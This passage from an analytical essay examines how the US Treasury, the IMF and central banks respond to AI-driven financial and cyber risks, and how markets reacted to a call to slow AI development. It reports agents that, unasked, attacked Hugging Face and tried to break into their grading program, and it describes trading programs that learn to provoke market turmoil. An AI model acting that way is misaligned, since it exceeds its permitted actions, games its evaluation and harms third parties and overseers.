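As of late November 2026, the Treasury does not appear to have published the draft or said that it had dropped or revised it. The draft's intended readers had an early chance to discuss the subject on 15 July, when Bessent chaired a closed meeting of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis to look for dangers that no single regulator would notice. Warsh and the heads of the agencies that supervise banks and markets attended. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the meeting, Treasury staff gave a presentation on the second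 quarter that included the implications of AI for capital markets. The readout does not mention the draft or give any conclusion about AI.

The Council met again on 29 September. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) carries the official summary, which calls the financial system "resilient and poised to support economic growth" and promises continued monitoring. The Council's 2026 annual report, which staff were planning in July, could still make some of the analysts' work public.

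The Treasury may have held the draft back for fear of upsetting the market, or because of party politics. Earlier in the year, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and colleagues had asked the Treasury to demand unpublished data from companies and report on the risks of AI debt. In June she proposed a bill that would require such a report. Releasing the draft that summer would have given her party an official document to quote in the midterm campaign. The draft may also have been stuck in clearance, because departments often take a long time to approve what their staff write.

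CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve made a similar comparison in November, likening investment in AI infrastructure to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. This shows that an official body could publish such a comparison, but the Fed is more independent of the White House than the Treasury is, and the election was over by then.

The draft is still among the best evidence from the AI boom that people inside a government were more worried than its leaders sounded. It does not show that Bessent was more worried than he sounded, because he did not write it and his opinion of it is not recorded. But it suggests that not everyone in the department had persuaded themselves to be confident. The Treasury's analysts wrote down their unwelcome assessments, which the central bank's staff in Dublin had not been willing to share. Civil service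 protections may have made that easier, although a nearby part of the same department was losing most of its staff.

### Cuts at the Office of Financial Research

The Office of Financial Research collects data and does research for the Oversight Council. It is needed because each agency sees only part of the financial system. A bank supervisor can see a bank's loan to a private credit fund, a markets regulator can see a data-centre company's bonds, and a state insurance commissioner can see an insurer's stake in the fund. Somebody has to combine this information to learn whether one bankruptcy would cause losses for the bank, the bondholders and the insurer.

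The U.S. Treasury's budget papers show how much it planned to shrink the office in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $119.1m | $110.7m | $85.5m |
| Research and analysis | $17.5m | $20.9m | $13.2m |
| Technology | $50.9m | $39.8m | $30.1m |
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 162 | 196 | 72 |

The office lost about half of its staff in 2025. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reports that it then faced a further 30 per cent cut. In March 2026 managers told staff to expect layoffs within weeks, and GovExec's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) calculates that these would bring the total loss since January 2025 to about 64 per cent.

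The Treasury defends the cuts as part of the administration's drive for efficiency. In an annual report quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, the office says that it had concentrated on its core work and used recent advances in AI to become more efficient. Some streamlining may have been reasonable, but the plan cuts staff numbers by 63 per cent from 2025 and spending by only 23 per cent. Large banks pay for the office through a levy, so most of the saving goes to them and not to taxpayers. GARP also mentions an attempt to close the office in 2025, which suggests that some people in Washington wanted less of this research regardless of the savings.

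Jack Reed (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Bessent on 24 March that the Oversight Council was neglecting its duty to look ahead for risks. He asked for a prompt review of the growing dangers in credit markets. Bessent had written in December 2025 that the Council should pay more attention to economic growth and to rules that hold growth back.

A general wish to shrink government and lighten financial regulation explains the cuts well enough. The dates do not support the idea that the cuts were an attempt to avoid finding out about an AI bubble. The Treasury had settled on 72 staff by June 2025, a year before the draft leaked and months before Furman's growth figure made AI dependence a political argument. NOTUS does not connect the draft with this office either. The Treasury will still have fewer people to trace who would lose money if data-centre loans go bad.

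### The banks' warning about payments

Bessent responded to the banks much sooner. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that he became more active in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's system for moving money between banks. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and neither the Treasury nor the Fed commented.

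Banks that hold accounts at the Federal Reserve can pay each other instantly through a system called Fedwire. In the first quarter of 2026, it handled more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, an average of about 887,000 transfers and $4.6 trillion each working day. At that rate, Fedwire carries a sum equal to the annual output of the United States in about seven working days. Because the same dollar may change hands many times, the total measures how much depends on the system, not how much money an outage would destroy.

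An interruption would spread because banks use incoming payments to make outgoing ones. Suppose a bank starts the day with $2 billion in its account at the Fed, owes other banks $10 billion and expects to receive $10 billion from them. If the incoming money stops, it can pay only $2 billion. The banks waiting for the other $8 billion may then be unable to make their own payments, even though every bank involved is solvent.

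Something close to this happened by accident in November 1985, when a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds and collecting the money for them, while it still had to pay for the bonds coming in. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. Such a loan works when one bank's computers fail, but it would help much less if the Fed's own payment system were down, because the Fed's loans reach banks through the same accounts.

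Banks had already been working with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to send money in an emergency, but according to Mueller the private alternatives cannot handle all the payments. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, made the problem more urgent that spring. In April Bessent and Powell, who was still chair of the Fed, met the chief executives of the largest banks to discuss the risks Mythos posed.

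The banks also had commercial reasons to speak up. They have warned that giving more nonbanks access to the Fed's payment systems could put those systems at risk, and these companies compete with them. But banks gain nothing from a Fedwire outage, and the Treasury uses Fedwire for its own payments, so the banks and the Treasury shared a strong interest in taking the threat seriously.

### The executive order and the export controls

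Over the next two months Bessent steered the administration away from its hands-off approach and helped shape an executive order on advanced models. The order set up a process for reviewing these models and put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber risks. Review was voluntary, so the order was far weaker than a law requiring independent tests before release, but it was still a considerable change for a White House that had spent the previous year trying to remove state rules on AI.

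The Commerce Department went further and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and on Fable, the version for ordinary customers. Export controls normally restrict who may receive a technology abroad. They are hard to apply to a model that people use over the internet, because the provider would have to know where its users are and perhaps their nationality. Both models went offline, and in late June Anthropic was negotiating with the administration over how to restore them. Mueller reported that the talks could delay the executive order.

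Fable was soon back on the market. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. It is unclear from the release alone whether the government had lifted the controls, granted Anthropic a licence or obtained changes to the model in return for allowing the release.

The controls are hard to reconcile with any theory that officials protect AI companies because the economy relies on them. The government had interrupted sales of the best products of Anthropic, a leading developer, in the middle of the boom. Anthropic was not yet listed on the stock market, which limited the direct effect on household savings. It had also quarrelled with the administration over regulation, so officials may have been less reluctant to hurt it than to hurt Nvidia. But Mueller cites a report in The Information that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release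 of a new model, which hostility to Anthropic cannot explain.

### Why the responses differed

The two warnings differ most obviously in how acting on them would affect the economy. Banks can strengthen their computers and prepare other ways to send money without anyone deciding that AI shares are overpriced. This costs them money but doesn't stop the boom. Officials have no similar fix for a bubble. If regulators make lenders more cautious about data centres, construction slows and share prices may drop, which is the loss that officials were hoping to avoid. An official who wanted above all to protect the economy could therefore act on the cyber threat and stay quiet about the market, even if he thought the two equally serious.

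Timing also mattered, because Bessent could expect to answer personally for a cyberattack on payments but might well have left office before the downturn that the analysts described. An attack could come within weeks and stop wage payments and bond sales on the same afternoon, and everyone would know that the Treasury was responsible for the financial system. The downturn would arrive slowly and have many causes.

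The people who gave the two warnings also differed in status. The heads of the largest banks can get a meeting with the Treasury secretary, and Mythos gave them something specific to discuss. The market warning came from analysts several levels below him. Kwak describes a similar influence of status, but here it helped a safety warning reach him.

On this evidence, a financial stake can make officials more alert to a danger from AI if the harm would hit the financial system soon and visibly. The stake alone did not cause the alarm. Banks had relied on Fedwire for decades and had long worried about it, and officials acted when a new model gave them reason to think an attack had become more likely. The stake probably ensured that this evidence reached a powerful minister who regarded it as his business.

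National security could also explain the whole response. Such concerns led the Commerce Department to impose the export controls and were also behind the request to OpenAI. Bessent said in June that the government was trying to balance innovation and safety to keep its lead over China. A foreign power that could disable American payments would be a military problem even if no bank had complained. This explanation fits the export controls better than the financial one does, especially as banks might have wanted to use Mythos to search for weaknesses in their own systems.

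This explanation fits Bessent's part less well. He met bankers and said he thought about AI every day because of the financial system. His department also received the clearinghouse, which a purely military policy would more naturally have placed elsewhere, though Bessent may have wanted it for the influence it brought. Most likely, worry about payments brought the Treasury into AI policy, and security officials had their own reasons to go further.

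Officials could give both warnings. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) publicly warned about both high AI share prices and the cyber risks from advanced models.

Bessent's concern about payments did not extend to AI safety in general. A banker is unlikely to bring him early evidence that a model could help someone spread a disease or could escape its developer's control, although either might do more economic damage than a one-day Fedwire outage. In New York in June, he said that when other leaders at a recent G7 meeting named safety and job losses as the risks of AI, he told them the biggest risk was China getting ahead.

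## What central banks and the IMF say about AI risk

Central banks and the IMF publish the kind of market warning that the US Treasury left in a draft. At its annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, the IMF told finance ministers that a fall in AI shares could harm economies around the world. These warnings suggest that dependence on AI does not stop officials from warning about at least some of its dangers, because investors study what these institutions publish, which should make them among the most likely to stay quiet. They say much less about the harm AI could do to people, and when they mention it, they focus mostly on how it would affect banks and investors.

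### How the IMF changed its mind about AI debt

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were financing the AI boom mainly with equity, so a fall in share prices need not spread to the financial system. A year later IMF staff took a different view in their *Global Financial Stability Report*, according to Realtid's Swedish article *IMF*. They reported that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds (which rating agencies consider fairly safe) had risen from under 1 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent, and that the cash these companies had left after investing was shrinking quickly.

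IMF staff were also concerned about companies that finance their own customers. They counted 14 deals since 2023 in which investors, chiefly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, on top of $650 billion in debt. In return, the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue from services and chip orders. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy $40 billion of computing from it. The cloud company then borrows $25 billion to build the data centres. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its $10 billion as well as the revenue that was going to repay its bonds, whereas an ordinary supplier would lose only the revenue.

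Shareholders have been borrowing too. Since 2024, hedge funds' equity positions and loans for buying shares have grown from 10 to about 15 per cent of the advanced economies' GDP. A fund with $100 of its own money and $200 of loans can buy $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 20 per cent, they are worth $240, and the fund has $40 of its own money left. To get back to $3 of shares for each $1 of its own money, it must sell half its shares, which pushes prices down further. The IMF's example is the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost money in July on concentrated AI investments and had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral.

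IMF staff noted "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than companies have planned, or may bring smaller economic gains, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Cheaper AI would disappoint data centre owners and could also give more people access to dangerous systems, so it might raise both market risk and safety risk.

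*IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that the IMF also wants limits on borrowing in the AI sector and in private credit, partly through rules on how much capital banks hold against such loans. These limits would probably slow construction, and the IMF proposed them even though they would cost the industry money. It had also revised its view within a year as the debt grew. Honest forecasters behave this way, and the IMF's staff did so much less readily before 2008.

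### What a crash would cost

Press reports give three different figures for the damage in the IMF's AI scenario. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) puts the loss at 1.1 per cent of global GDP by 2028, with American output down 1.8 per cent. The Jakarta Post puts it at 0.4 per cent of global GDP by 2028. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Wall Street Journal report, says global growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower.

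These figures cannot all describe the same scenario, since losing 1.3 points of growth in 2028 would leave output about 1.3 per cent below the main forecast that year, unless output had previously been above it. The Jakarta Post mentions only a decline in AI investment, whereas the 1.1 per cent figure also includes a steep fall in asset prices. If that explains the gap between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent, falling asset prices account for nearly two-thirds of the larger loss. Furman attributed about half of AI's effect on American GDP to the stock market, so this reading is plausible. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, 0.4 per cent is about $480 billion and 1.1 per cent about $1.3 trillion.

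In the IMF's scenario, investors lose confidence because AI earns less than they hoped. American companies invest less, and Asian exports and the dollar weaken. The 1.8 per cent loss for the United States is more than twice what Furman found when he simulated an end to the data-centre boom and the gains in AI shares. The IMF did not say how likely the scenario was. Petya Koeva Brooks, its deputy research director, thought even this sharp a drop was unlikely to bring global growth down to recession levels.

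That reassurance deserves some caution. The Federal Reserve's staff also expected a fall in house prices to do only modest damage, because their models hardly included banks. The IMF's stability report describes the loans and circular deals that could make an AI crash worse, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the model accounts for them.

In its main forecast, the IMF assumes that demand for AI will moderate and expects global growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). South Korea's main share index closed 5.5 per cent lower on the day the IMF published the forecast, during a sell-off of AI shares across Asia. 凤凰网 attributes that week's falls to worries about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI developers.

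The IMF publishes these reports on a fixed timetable, every spring and autumn, which makes it easier to warn. Investors learn little from the date of a routine report, but they might wonder what a finance minister knew if he suddenly called a press conference about AI shares. The cost of a warning (m in the earlier calculation) is therefore lower for the IMF than for a minister, so the IMF has less reason to stay silent.

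### Central banks on shares and borrowing

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, has tracked the same shift from cash to debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. In July 2026, the Bank pointed to increased borrowing in stock markets and the AI giants' growing bond sales, according to Realtid.

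The European Central Bank raised concerns in its November 2025 *Financial Stability Review* about the high prices of AI shares, the concentration of the market in a few American companies, and investment funds that might have to sell quickly if savers withdrew their money. European savers can therefore lose money in an AI crash even though Europe has few large AI companies.

*Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) is a paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. It found that private credit funds charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that assumed extraordinary growth. A business with such uncertain prospects would normally pay more to borrow, so either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the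 profits.

The Federal Reserve has compared AI with the telecoms boom, in which companies borrowed to lay far more cable than customers needed and many went bankrupt. A simple version of the dependence theory, in which exposed governments deny market risk, cannot explain this comparison, because the Fed serves the economy with the most AI wealth. The theory could still apply to elected politicians, who are less protected than central bankers from voters or an angry president.

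### Accidents as a blow to confidence

The IMF discusses the misuse of AI. The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026) reports that the IMF warned in May 2026 that losses from extreme cyber incidents could leave banks short of funds and raise doubts about their solvency. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that by October the IMF's stability report listed cyberattacks as one of "three salient risks", alongside an AI crash and a jump in government bond yields. In more than 70 per cent of cases so far in 2026, software companies had almost no time to repair a weakness before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. The IMF acknowledged that AI also helps defenders.

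Central banks and the IMF discuss loss of control more briefly. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva (2026) wrote that unsettling incidents involving the most advanced models could dent confidence and threaten financial stability. 凤凰网 reports that the IMF also said complex AI programs getting out of control could shake investors' faith in AI.

In these statements, central banks and the IMF judge an AI accident mainly by its effect on the financial system. The IMF's discussion covers the loss of wealth in AI shares (d·S in the earlier calculation), but it covers harm outside the markets (H) only when that harm passes through banks and payments. If AI helped someone spread a disease, the deaths would matter in this framework only through lost work, spending and confidence. An institution that reasons this way can be alert to AI accidents and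 still greatly underestimate how bad they would be.

The Bank of England came closer to describing a loss of control in *Financial Stability in Focus*, an April 2025 paper on AI in finance. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered trading programs that learn that market turmoil is profitable and then, without being told to, act to make it more likely. The committee considered this because it would damage markets, but it is also a small-scale example of a safety risk, since the system pursues its goal in a way its owners did not intend.

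The focus is this narrow largely because of the institutions' mandates. Georgieva promised the IMF's help with AI "within our core macroeconomic mandate". The Bank of England's committee exists to protect the financial system, and the Federal Reserve is responsible for employment and prices. None of them employs many people who can judge whether a model might escape its developer's control, and a central bank that gave opinions on this would risk criticism for going beyond its job.

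But these mandates do not prevent an institution from studying physical dangers that affect the economy. Silvana Tenreyro, who succeeded Gourinchas, listed extreme weather among the threats to growth, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. The IMF also calculated that oil prices above $130 a barrel through the first quarter of 2027 would take half a percentage point off that year's growth. It could calculate this without predicting how the war in the Middle East would go. Its economists could similarly assume that a serious accident led governments to shut the largest data centres for six months, and calculate the effect on output without estimating how likely the accident was. Lack of expertise is therefore a weaker reason for omitting the scenario than for omitting its probability, which it does justify.

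### "If the car runs over people"

Georgieva gave stronger warnings in person than in her article. On a panel in Bangkok on 16 October, she said that without safeguards "the risks may exceed the opportunities" and that she was not sure society had the ethical foundation it needed (AsiaOne, *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards*, 2026). She compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might fly off the track and kill spectators. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes her telling the industry that its work could benefit humanity enormously, but that this would be worth less "if the car runs over people".

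Georgieva seems to have moved between market risk and safety risk without separating them. She spoke on the panel about the shock to the economy if AI did not raise productivity quickly, and the Jakarta Post suggests that she was linking regulation to future investment. That reading is too narrow, because the comparison with dead spectators suggests that she was also talking about safety.

Georgieva considered it appropriate for the industry to regulate itself, with input from society and from the main AI countries, because governments were badly placed to oversee something that changes so fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the same panel and asked for more regulation than she did, although it would cover his own company. He said that Anthropic tested its systems and published details of the tests, but that this should not be completely voluntary. Georgieva could doubt governments'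 ability to regulate AI without having any stake in AI shares. Her position also resembles the deference that IMF staff showed to large central banks before 2008.

Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, said the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to possible good news, such as AI. She was also negotiating with other member countries to have a joint statement call AI "super intelligence", the administration's new name for it. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, said he would keep calling it artificial intelligence.

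Browne's complaint is a clear example of a heavily exposed government pressing an independent institution to sound more optimistic. IMF staff admitted after 2008 that they had hesitated to criticise the largest members. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the executive directors, who represent member governments, discussed the report on 28 September, two weeks before it was published. The published warnings were still blunt, so any pressure at that stage did not remove them. Browne could also have sincerely believed that the IMF's view was lopsided. A forecaster who lists five ways the economy could do badly and one way it could do well may be biased towards pessimism.

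Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a meeting of financiers in October that he was more optimistic than he had been a month earlier that countries would agree on standards for testing AI. Such standards concern what AI systems can do, so at least one central banker was interested in AI's safety risks as well as share prices.

### Warsh's case for lower interest rates

An official who warns about every danger in a stability report can still overestimate AI's benefits in a forecast. Kevin Warsh, now the chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in The Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that AI would raise productivity and hold down inflation. Central banks raise interest rates when people try to buy more than the economy can produce. If AI lets companies produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow faster without raising prices, and the Fed has less need for high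 rates.

Supporters of this view cite Alan Greenspan, who suspected in 1996 that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed and persuaded his colleagues at the Federal Reserve to hold off raising rates. He was right about productivity, and unemployment fell to about 4 per cent while inflation stayed low. But the Fed raised its main rate from 4.75 to 6.5 per cent between June 1999 and May 2000, so the decade does not show that a productivity boom allows low rates indefinitely.

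Faster growth also raises the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Companies want to borrow more when investment pays better, and households save less when they expect higher incomes. The Taylor rule, a common guide to setting rates, shows how these effects compete:

interest rate = neutral rate after inflation + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap.

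The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lowers inflation by 0.4 points and expands capacity enough to lower the output gap by 0.4 points. Under the rule, the interest rate should then fall by 0.8 points (1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4). If the neutral rate also rises by half a point, the interest rate should fall by 0.3 points. If the neutral rate rises by a full point, the interest rate should rise by 0.2 points.

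Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in February 2026 that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lowering rates. Timing also weakens the case for cuts, because companies are buying chips and electricity now, but most of the productivity gains have yet to arrive. According to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*, the IMF found that AI demand was "contributing to inflationary pressures and financial fragility", and that whether it would lead to faster productivity growth "remains to be seen". Fed economists had found that more expensive memory chips were raising American inflation. Under the Taylor rule, rates should rise by 0.5 percentage points if AI spending raises inflation by 0.2 points and pushes output 0.4 per cent further above capacity, even if the neutral rate stays the same.

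The most optimistic of the IMF's three AI scenarios resembles Warsh's forecast, with rapid adoption, strong growth and low inflation. In another, chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a time before AI delivers the expected productivity gains. Warsh could therefore be right about AI's long-term effects and still cut rates too early.

In Bangkok in October he called AI the most consequential change to the economy in his lifetime and again described it as a long-run boost to supply. But he warned that the path there was "likely to be a very bumpy one", because nobody fully understood the technology or knew which companies would dominate it. He was more careful than in his article of the previous year, though the uncertainty he described was about economics.

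His optimism has several possible sources. He held this view before he joined the Fed, and the president who appointed him had long demanded lower rates. Lower rates would also support AI shares and reduce the cost of the federal debt. A government that wants lower rates has reason to like a productivity forecast that makes them look prudent. If the Fed cut rates because it expected AI's benefits, it would also have a stronger interest in those benefits arriving on time. A long pause in AI development for safety would then disrupt its plans for inflation.

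### AI in budget forecasts

Georgieva estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would make output about 5 per cent higher by the end than it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain for a finance ministry. For example, a government might have debt equal to its annual GDP, pay 4 per cent interest and run a deficit of 2 per cent of GDP before interest. If the economy grows by 4 per cent a year in money terms, debt reaches 120 per cent of GDP after ten years. If it grows by 4.5 per cent, debt reaches only about 115 per cent, without any tax rises or spending cuts.

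Independent budget forecasters have so far been cautious about AI's effect on productivity. The US Congressional Budget Office assumed in February 2026 that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility cut its forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.3 to 1 per cent in November 2025, despite the excitement about AI. In April 2026, the IMF treated strong productivity gains as a possibility that could lift growth above its main forecast.

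Even if AI brings the expected growth, tax revenue may not rise. Georgieva warns that AI could reduce income from work and erode the tax base, since governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 30 per cent in tax, and companies keep 40 and pay 15 per cent, so the government collects 24. If AI raises output to 105 but wages fall to 50 and profits rise to 55, the government collects only 23.25.

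Governments that make their own forecasts have tended to be too optimistic. Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist, compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). The table shows how much, on average, governments overestimated growth and their budget balance.

| Forecast made | Growth too high by | Budget balance too high by |
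|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two years ahead | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three years ahead | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

The bias was greater during booms, when governments tended to forecast that the boom would last and so saw no need to save. Honest forecasters could make the same mistake by extending recent trends, and the deep recession of 2008–09 makes earlier forecasts look worse. But Frankel found more bias among euro countries, whose governments had promised to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. A government close to that limit could meet it on paper by forecasting more growth, so it had a motive for optimism that other governments lacked.

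Chile was the main exception, although its public finances depend heavily on copper. From 2000 its government had to base the budget on long-run estimates of the copper price and economic growth, which it left to independent expert panels. Its forecasts were not overoptimistic on average, even in booms. A state that relies on taxes from AI shares could similarly ask outsiders to estimate how much of that revenue will last.

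## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

Officials who keep quiet about AI to avoid frightening investors have to guess how investors would react to a warning. In September 2026 the head of a leading developer issued one, and his main rivals backed him. Chip shares fell sharply on the next trading day, but the American stock market as a whole closed only about half a per cent lower.

### What Amodei asked for

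On Saturday 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months, which assumes that more capable agents would behave similarly.

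His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some cooperation between rivals raises legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

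Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He believed that an extra year or two of research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until at least 2027 because of his concerns about safety. Anthropic continued with its own listing. Investors therefore had to respond to a warning, a promise of slower work and a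 postponed share sale at the same time.

### Chipmakers fell and some of their customers rose

The table compares early prices on Monday 14 September with closing prices. The early prices come from The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), and the closing prices come from The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

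| | Early fall | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | 6% | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Micron (memory chips) | 6.7% | Over 5% |
| AMD (processors) | 5.6% | Over 4% |
| Nasdaq 100 (large, mostly technology companies) | 1.7% | 0.82% |

The S&P 500 closed down 0.48 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite down 0.56 per cent. The Nasdaq 100 recovered half of its early loss, while the chip index recovered almost none. Abroad, SK Hynix fell 6.3 per cent, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, was down 13.2 per cent at its lowest point. TSMC lost only 1.2 per cent.

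Rising shares in the S&P 500 outnumbered falling ones by 1.3 to one. Shares in CrowdStrike and other cybersecurity companies rose by 12 to 14 per cent, presumably because investors expected customers to want more protection against AI attacks.

Several hyperscalers rose too. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet rose almost 2 per cent that morning, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta about 1.4 per cent, while Amazon fell about 1.6 per cent. The Straits Times reports that Meta fell, probably because it quotes a price from a different time that morning. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed 2.79 per cent higher, so the two companies' gains probably lasted.

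Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained to Roytburg why a slower race could suit these companies. They have to keep building data centres to meet demand if AI keeps improving quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the income from what they have already built. Amazon's cash flow surged when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic.

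A hypothetical hyperscaler takes in $150 billion a year from its operations and spends $130 billion on data centres, leaving $20 billion. If slower AI progress cut its takings to $140 billion but let it spend only $70 billion on data centres, it would have $70 billion left, and the chipmakers and builders that supply it would lose $60 billion in orders. A hyperscaler that had borrowed heavily would benefit less, because it would still have to pay its debts and rents while demand for computing grew more slowly.

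### Separating the essay from the day's other news

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They first measure how the share normally moves with the market, using perhaps six months of earlier trading. They then subtract the movement that this relationship predicts for the day of the news:

unexplained return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

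Here a is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and b is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. Suppose, with invented values, that a is zero and b is 2 for chip shares. The S&P 500 fell by 0.48 per cent, so the expected fall in chip shares would be 0.96 per cent. They fell by 5.9 per cent, which leaves about 4.9 per cent unexplained. Economists would compare that with the unexplained movements on ordinary days. If these are typically around 2 per cent, 4.9 per cent is unusual, but volatile shares sometimes move that far without major news.

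The method works best when the news comes out at a known minute and nothing else happens. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could also consider Altman's interview and the first official replies before American trading resumed. The S&P 500 is also a poor benchmark because it contains so many AI companies. If the essay pulled the whole index down, subtracting the index's fall removes part of the effect economists want to measure.

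Oil and interest rates also make the day's losses harder to explain. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68, and the interest rate on ten-year American government debt briefly passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2023. Traders saw a 90 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its main rate that Wednesday, which it did. Investors had largely allowed for the rise, so only a change in its likelihood should have moved prices on the Monday. Brent settled only 1 per cent higher than on the previous trading day, so oil could explain a good part of the morning's losses but much less of those at the close. dpa-AFX attributes the afternoon's recovery partly to easing oil prices.

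Expensive oil and higher interest rates hurt most businesses, yet most shares in the S&P 500 rose while chip shares fell sharply. The call for a slowdown therefore probably explains most of the fall in chip shares. Its effect on the whole market is much less certain, because a fall of 0.48 per cent is ordinary for a single day. Some of that fall also came from unrelated news. Bank of America's shares, for example, fell 5.1 per cent after its chief executive predicted lower fees.

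### Nvidia's record in October

Nvidia, the most valuable chipmaker, regained its 14 September losses within seven weeks. Its shares reached an all-time high of $239.24 in October, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. In November they fell to around $130 after Huang resigned, and the S&P 500 entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 per cent from its peak. Investors were then worried about Nvidia's leadership, borrowing costs and Democratic restrictions on data centres. The S&P 500 fell about nine times as much two days after the election as it had on 14 September.

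Nvidia's shares may have recovered because investors decided that no slowdown was coming, so the recovery does not prove that the warning was harmless. Luria doubted from the start that there would be a slowdown, since the companies had not announced a halt to training. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American housing before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery" that covered for slowing growth. Morgan Stanley still expected AI spending to pass $1.2 trillion by 2027. The president had also said he was against a slowdown before American trading resumed, which gave investors another reason to doubt that one would happen.

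### Replies from Washington and Beijing

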